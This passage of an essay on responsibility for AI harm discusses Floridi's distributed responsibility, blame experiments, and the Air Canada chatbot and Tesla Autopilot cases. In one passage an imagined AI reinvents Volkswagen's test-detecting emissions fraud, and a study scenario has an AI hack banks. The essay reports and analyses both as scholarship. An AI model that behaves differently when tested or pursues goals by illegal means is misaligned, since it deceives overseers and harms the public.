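| Two suppliers halve theirs to 0.25%, two stay at 0.5% | 1.49% |
| All four halve theirs to 0.25% | 0.996% |

The distributed moral action here is the breach of the overall limit. The loss of a particular letter is usually simpler, since in more than 99% of cases only one part will have failed, and investigators may be able to identify it from the system's logs. The network that caused the breach consists of the four suppliers and the hospital, which connected the parts and wrote the contracts. At the third step, all five are fully responsible. They then have to correct the outcome, and the table shows that no supplier can do so by improving its own product. If two suppliers halve their failure rates, the investigators measure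 again, find that the whole system still fails 1.49% of the time, and repeat the steps until the other two have halved theirs.

Floridi's rule would help most before the hospital switched the system on. If all five knew that each would answer for the total, each would have a reason to ask for the others' failure rates and multiply the four numbers, which takes a minute. The rule also helps when outsiders cannot inspect a commercial system, because the firms that hold the records must show why they should be excused. But holding the hospital alone responsible might prompt the same calculation, so the example does not prove that everyone has to be held responsible.

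Floridi regards the first two steps as conceptually uncontroversial but concedes that they may sometimes be impossible to carry out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, real networks are hard to trace partly because people and technical components divide tasks and affect each other differently in different settings. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes software made by a loose collective in which no programmer knows much about the field where people use it. It also discusses a hypothetical AI system that people trust to settle a certain kind of dispute and that keeps running after its owner has gone. Under Floridi's proposal, everyone who helped build such a system is still responsible by default, but there may be nobody left who can correct it.

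### Fairness, caution and power

Many people will think it unfair to hold someone responsible for a harm they could not have prevented. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* sets out the principle behind this reaction, that blame requires some control. A driver whose car loses a wheel is blameless if she drove responsibly, had the car checked regularly and could not have foreseen the fault. The philosopher Andreas Matthias applied the principle to machines that learn. Their users and makers may have too little control to deserve blame, and blaming the machine seems to make little sense, so there may be nobody to blame.

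Floridi has two replies. The first is that some responsibility is tragic, and people are sometimes answerable for what they could not have avoided. The second is that common knowledge partly offsets the unfairness, since the agents know the rule in advance and its purpose is to prevent harm, not to punish. The second reply is better, but advance notice helps only those who can act on it. A supplier that knows the rule but cannot find out the other suppliers' failure rates is no better off.

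Floridi also seems to use "responsible" in two senses. He defines it as being open to praise or blame, yet defends the rule by saying it is not meant for blaming. The rule is easy to defend if it means that every contributor has to explain its part and help put matters right, but that is closer to accountability. The driver with the lost wheel is still a counterexample if the rule means that every contributor deserves full blame.

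The rule may also make people too cautious. Floridi foresees that some cyclists would never ride in pairs, in case a third came along, and that a reckless newcomer could force a careful rider to drop out. If using a common pasture even once made a farmer fully responsible for its ruin, nobody would graze animals there. Floridi replies that reckless agents are still individually responsible for their recklessness, that careful agents can put pressure on them, and that incentives can encourage reasonable risks, much as insurance does in business. He would also match responsibility to each agent's ability to avoid the harm. These measures could work, but matching responsibility to ability gives up equal responsibility in many of the cases that matter.

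Unequal power is the hardest problem for the default, and Floridi raises it in a footnote. A successful executive can challenge a boss's immoral plan or resign in protest, while a young employee may not be in a position to do either. He accepts that common knowledge does not solve this and says someone will have to judge the circumstances. In AI the inequality can be extreme. The poorly paid workers who label training data help to cause what a model later does, so by default they would be as responsible as the company's directors until someone considered how little choice they had. A rule that started from people's ability to change the outcome would not put them in that position.

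### Can the AI system be one of the responsible agents?

Floridi's network can include artificial agents as well as human ones. An agent has to regulate its own actions to a significant extent, interact with other agents and its surroundings, and learn from those interactions by changing the rules it follows. A gun or a speed bump doesn't meet these conditions, but Floridi says most people and some artificial systems do. He mentions the bots that made about 15% of all edits to Wikipedia in 2014, though he leaves the question of who is responsible for their mistakes to another article. None of the conditions requires understanding, which fits his later account of AI as agency without intelligence.

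The learning condition excludes more systems than it may seem to. If the supplier of the hospital's language model fixes its parameters before delivery, the model learns nothing from the letters it loses. The supplier's engineers learn from them and then retrain the model. A system that records its mistakes and uses the record later comes closer to meeting the condition by itself.

Figà-Talamanca, in *From AI to Octopi and Back*, denies that such conditions are enough even for agency. The paper criticises an earlier version, by Floridi and J. W. Sanders, which requires a system to be interactive, autonomous and adaptive. An octopus's tentacle is all three. It responds to touch and chemicals, moves without instructions from the brain and appears to store movement patterns acquired through experience. It even keeps its reflexes for up to three hours after being severed. But if a severed tentacle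 curled round some food, an observer could not call this fetching, because fetching means bringing food to the animal's mouth. Figà-Talamanca concludes that a tentacle is not an agent because it cannot both generate and pursue goals, and that present AI systems cannot either.

A defender might answer that Floridi is interested in the moral effects of whole systems. Figà-Talamanca replies that a component can matter to those effects without being an agent. The hospital example supports this, since the booking software adds to the 2% whether or not anyone calls it an agent. The objection therefore challenges the inclusion of the AI system among the responsible agents, but does not affect the rule for people and firms.

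Others would give AI systems a larger moral role. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* argues that some realistic AI systems can be blameworthy, by combining a theory that bases blame on desires with standard theories of desire. The paper considers only whether an act can reflect on the system that performed it, and grants that a sceptic could treat the conclusion as a reason to reject one of the theories. *AI and Ethics When Human Beings Collaborate With AI Agents* adopts an approach it attributes to Floridi and asks what responsibilities people and AI agents share for their joint results. It likens the approach to collective responsibility, but Floridi resists this comparison because he holds each agent responsible rather than the group.

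Critics of the word "agent" fear that it lets companies shift blame onto their products. Under Floridi's rule it should not, because adding an AI system to the list of agents does not reduce anyone else's responsibility. The hospital and its four suppliers would each remain fully responsible for the lost letters, and they would still have to pay for the repairs, since the language model has no money and cannot renegotiate a contract.

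## Holding people and firms to answer for AI harm

Timaite and Castelle share the fear that the word "agent" shields companies. This fear is partly a prediction about how people assign blame, so researchers can test it. An essay on AIhub similarly argues that mistaking a system's ability to run unaided for moral agency lets people deflect responsibility. Disputes over what counts as an agent are older than chatbots; Casper (1994), in *Reframing and grounding nonhuman agency*, asked what makes a fetus one. The political theorist Sharon Krause, in *Agency*, explains that the answer matters because the concept separates sources of activity that people can hold to account from those they cannot. Nobody can demand an explanation from Hurricane Katrina, for example. A company could try to avoid blame either by treating its chatbot as a non-agent and calling the harm bad luck, or by treating it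 as an agent and saying the chatbot was responsible.

Spreading agency across a network is open to a similar objection, because everyone in the network can blame someone else. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. The causes included software errors, poor testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and weak follow-up of accident reports. Investigators found it hard to blame any single person, and anyone responsible for one of these causes could truthfully point to the others as an excuse. But many of the people involved could have acted differently, so the difficulty is working out who should answer for what.

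### What people do when they can blame the machine

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (March 2026) reports an experiment with a two-by-two design, in which each participant read one of two versions of a story and rated both the human and the AI in it. In one version, the AI tells the human to generate money and the human independently decides to hack banks. In the other, they swap roles. Participants gave more blame to whichever did the hacking, and also rated it as more of a cause and better able to foresee the result.

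So a user who sets a broad aim and leaves the method to an AI system may get less blame than the system does. This gives the critics some support, but they are mainly worried about companies, not users. The researchers added the developer in a further experiment. Blame ratings also don't have to add up to a fixed total, so a participant can blame the AI heavily without blaming anyone else less.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) reviews earlier studies, which had mixed results. In one, people read stories based on real AI failures. When a story involved a moral violation, they judged the AI's conduct more wrong, but they did not judge the firm, its programmers or the users any more harshly. One study of shared driving found less blame for the automated driver when both drivers erred, while another found more blame for automated drivers in every situation it tested. When researchers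 asked about money, respondents held both developers and users responsible but expected developers to pay more. People may therefore blame a machine and still expect its maker to pay.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, published in November 2026, reports a new experiment that is closer to what happens in court. Mock jurors divide fault among the parties, and the experiment compares their allocations before and after the AI is removed from the list. Suppose a juror gives the AI 40%, the company 30%, the user 20% and the victim 10%. If the AI's 40% all goes to the company once the AI is removed, the company's share rises to 70%, which means that listing the AI had shielded the company. If it all goes to the victim, the victim's share rises to 50%, and in some American states an injured person with half the fault recovers no damages.

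Swapping roles changes what the AI did, and removing the AI from the list changes whom people can blame, so neither isolates the effect of calling it an agent. To measure that effect, researchers would have to give two groups the same account of a harm, call the system "software" for one group and an "autonomous agent" for the other, and compare how much each group blames the company.

### Keeping responsibility with humans

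Johnson and Verdicchio (2018), in *AI, agency and responsibility*, accept that machines take part in actions but deny that this makes them responsible. They distinguish causal agency, which anything has if it helps cause a result, from intentional agency, which in their view only humans have. An alarm clock that alerts someone has causal agency, and a person who says it is time to go has both kinds. They use a third term, triadic agency, for cases where people act through technology. In these cases a user has a goal, a designer makes an artifact to achieve it, and the artifact supplies some of the causal power.

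Johnson and Verdicchio's example is the Volkswagen emissions fraud, which American regulators uncovered in 2015. Software in the company's diesel cars detected when a car was being tested and turned on equipment that cut emissions. In normal driving it turned the equipment off, and emissions rose to up to 40 times the legal limit. In their analysis, top management was the user, the engineers were the designers and the software was the artifact. The fraud needed all three, but only the managers and engineers had intentions, so only they could be responsible. Management blamed the engineers, saying they had acted on their own. Johnson and Verdicchio reply that managers had set the targets and created a culture in which engineers were afraid to report that they could not meet them.

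They then imagine that Volkswagen replaces its engineers with an advanced AI, which invents the same trick. This scenario was futuristic when they wrote it but is much less so now that AI agents write software. They argue that the AI would still have no intentions, so investigators should examine the managers who commissioned it and the people who built it. Investigators should ask whether the managers requested solutions regardless of legality, and whether the builders asked if the AI would operate where legal limits applied.

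Johnson and Verdicchio give two reasons for keeping responsibility with humans. Their first, weaker reason is that AI is computational and intentions are not, though they concede that they have no decisive evidence against the opposing view. Their second is that responsibility is a way of motivating people, so it belongs with those who can make harm less likely. This would hold even if machines turned out to have intentions. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that the law can treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular purposes while keeping humans responsible and without granting the system personhood.

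In *Beyond Personhood*, Dai (2024) also denies that AI systems can bear moral responsibility. Dai borrows three conditions for responsibility from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit: the agent faces a moral choice, can judge the options and has enough control to choose between them. Dai grants that a language model might meet the first two but doubts that it meets the third. A model that can use tools has more control than one that only writes text, so this argument is weaker for today's agents than for the chatbots of 2024. Tool use does not weaken the argument from motivation, because managers and engineers still decide what to build and where to use it.

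Tracing an AI system's action back to a person does not necessarily show that the person was at fault. Johnson and Verdicchio say that people would be responsible for the system's behaviour however distant their decisions were, at least for negligence. But people are negligent only if they failed to take a precaution that a reasonable person would have taken, and the longer the chain from decision to harm, the harder it is to name that precaution. Their triad of user, designer and artifact also leaves out a motorist who buys a car with driver-assistance software, because by "user" they mean whoever commissions the technology.

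### A child's wristband

The sociologist Cordula Kropp and the child psychiatrist Tobias Renner give a rival answer in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility* (2026). They hold that responsibility arises within a network and cannot be attributed to separate actors. They build the argument around a boy they call Noah, whose case they condensed from current observations in child psychiatry. Noah learned to wash his hands regularly when the pandemic began, and within two years the habit had become a compulsion. Three years later his family finally secured therapy for him, during which they were invited to join a study of a "smart wristband". The wristband measures skin conductance and heart rate variability and gives him a gentle impulse when his stress rises, so that he can use what he has learned in therapy before the urge takes over.

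Nobody controls the whole arrangement. The therapists depend on sensor data without fully understanding how it is processed, the wristband cannot detect its own malfunctions, and researchers have little comparative data for children. A badly calibrated device could lead to a wrong diagnosis. Blaming one technician for that would not change the rest of the arrangement, including the shortage of therapy places that makes such devices attractive.

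Kropp and Renner also criticize Johnson and Verdicchio for overlooking how often humans behave automatically. Noah first washed for a reason but later could not fully control it, and the wristband is supposed to help him decide consciously again. This is a good objection to drawing a sharp line between human intention and mechanical cause. It does less to excuse the adults, since nothing suggests that the researchers chose the wristband under a compulsion.

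Kropp and Renner's own account of how AI enters a clinic counts against their main claim. They write that "certain actors authorize the introduction of AI" and that none of those actors is the AI. They call the organization's decision to adopt it the decisive moment. If so, someone can ask the people who approved the wristband what they knew about its accuracy for children. Kropp and Renner would answer that such decisions are usually collective and draw on many kinds of expertise. But a hospital board is also a separate actor, and a patient can sue the hospital. Their more modest claim still holds that nobody can fix each participant's share in advance, without looking at how the network operates.

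They recognize the danger that their view could lead therapists, technicians and families to each assume that someone else will take responsibility. One of the seven guidelines they offer in response calls for continuous validation of the models and calibrations. That is sensible advice, but a clinic can follow it only by making a particular person or firm responsible for the checking.

When nobody has settled beforehand who is responsible for harm, blame often lands on whoever was closest. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone", a term that *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* uses for excessive responsibility placed on the nearest human operator. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a person with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame and protects the system. One operator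 of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, had grown so used to cryptic error messages, most of them unrelated to patient safety, that she failed to notice when the machine was set to overdose a patient. She could have stopped the treatment, but she had learned to ignore the warnings by using an interface that other people had designed.

### An airline's chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Under the policy on another page of the site, they could not apply after travelling. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused the refund.

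According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal said this amounted to claiming that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the claim remarkable. It held that a chatbot is just part of the airline's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. The tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

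Air Canada's argument would have been weak even if the chatbot had been an agent in the legal sense, because employers and principals generally answer for what their agents do on their behalf, as the airline would for its call centre staff. Other courts do not have to follow a small-claims ruling from British Columbia, and the airline gave the tribunal little evidence or argument. Still, the tribunal reached its decision without any theory of machine agency, by asking who owed the customer a duty, whether they had met it and what their failure had cost.

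### A driver, a phone and Autopilot

*Benavides v. Tesla* was harder because a human driver had plainly done something wrong. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system engaged, when he dropped his phone and bent down to pick it up. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

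In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. Reuters (2025) reported $129 million in compensation, of which Tesla owed 33%, and a further $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. McGee was not a defendant and will not pay his share.

| | Share of fault | Share of the compensation | Punitive damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGee | 67% | About $86 million, which he will not pay | None |
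| Tesla | 33% | About $43 million | $200 million |

The percentages measure fault, not causation. McGee's inattention and the car were both necessary for the crash, but jurors can still compare how badly each party behaved. They could weigh how Tesla had marketed Autopilot against McGee's failure to keep looking at the road.

McGee fits Elish's description only partly. He was the nearest human and took most of the fault, but he had far more control than her term implies, because he could have left the phone on the floor. The jury also did not put all the blame on him. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) took the result as a warning that Tesla's strategy of blaming the driver may not work with juries.

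Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict on 20 February 2026, but it could still change on appeal. Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla's conduct was not reprehensible enough to deserve punishment, and notes that the jury held the driver mainly responsible. Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the net compensation. If that means three times Tesla's share, the limit would be about $128 million. A ruling on the punitive damages alone would leave Tesla's 33% share of the responsibility in place, but a ruling that the company was not liable at all would remove the case's main lesson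 for other manufacturers.

Dividing fault also requires evidence, and the manufacturer holds much of it. Electrek reports that the judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist. Without such data, a jury is more likely to consider only the driver and his phone.

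### Software as a product in the European Union

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier to hold software companies liable for harm. It expressly counts software as a product and applies to products that firms put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. If several firms are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them, and the firms can then divide the cost among themselves. Like Floridi's faultless responsibility, this rule makes each contributor answerable for the whole, but it applies only to firms that are already liable for a defect.

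A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier for people to prove fault when a system is opaque. Giessler (2026) notes that the EU withdrew it in October 2025, and that the product directive still does not cover harm that emerges from a system without a defect.

That gap shows how a claim can fail when many parties cause a harm together. Moffatt recovered money although a chatbot supplied the words, and the Miami jury held Tesla liable although a driver was mostly at fault, so shared causation was not a defence in either case. Both claims depended on finding that a particular company had done something wrong. The four suppliers in the hospital example had all kept to their contracts, and a patient who sued one of them might be unable to point to a defect or a broken promise. The patient would have a better claim against the hospital, which chose the parts, connected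 them and could have worked out beforehand that together they would lose about 2% of its urgent letters.
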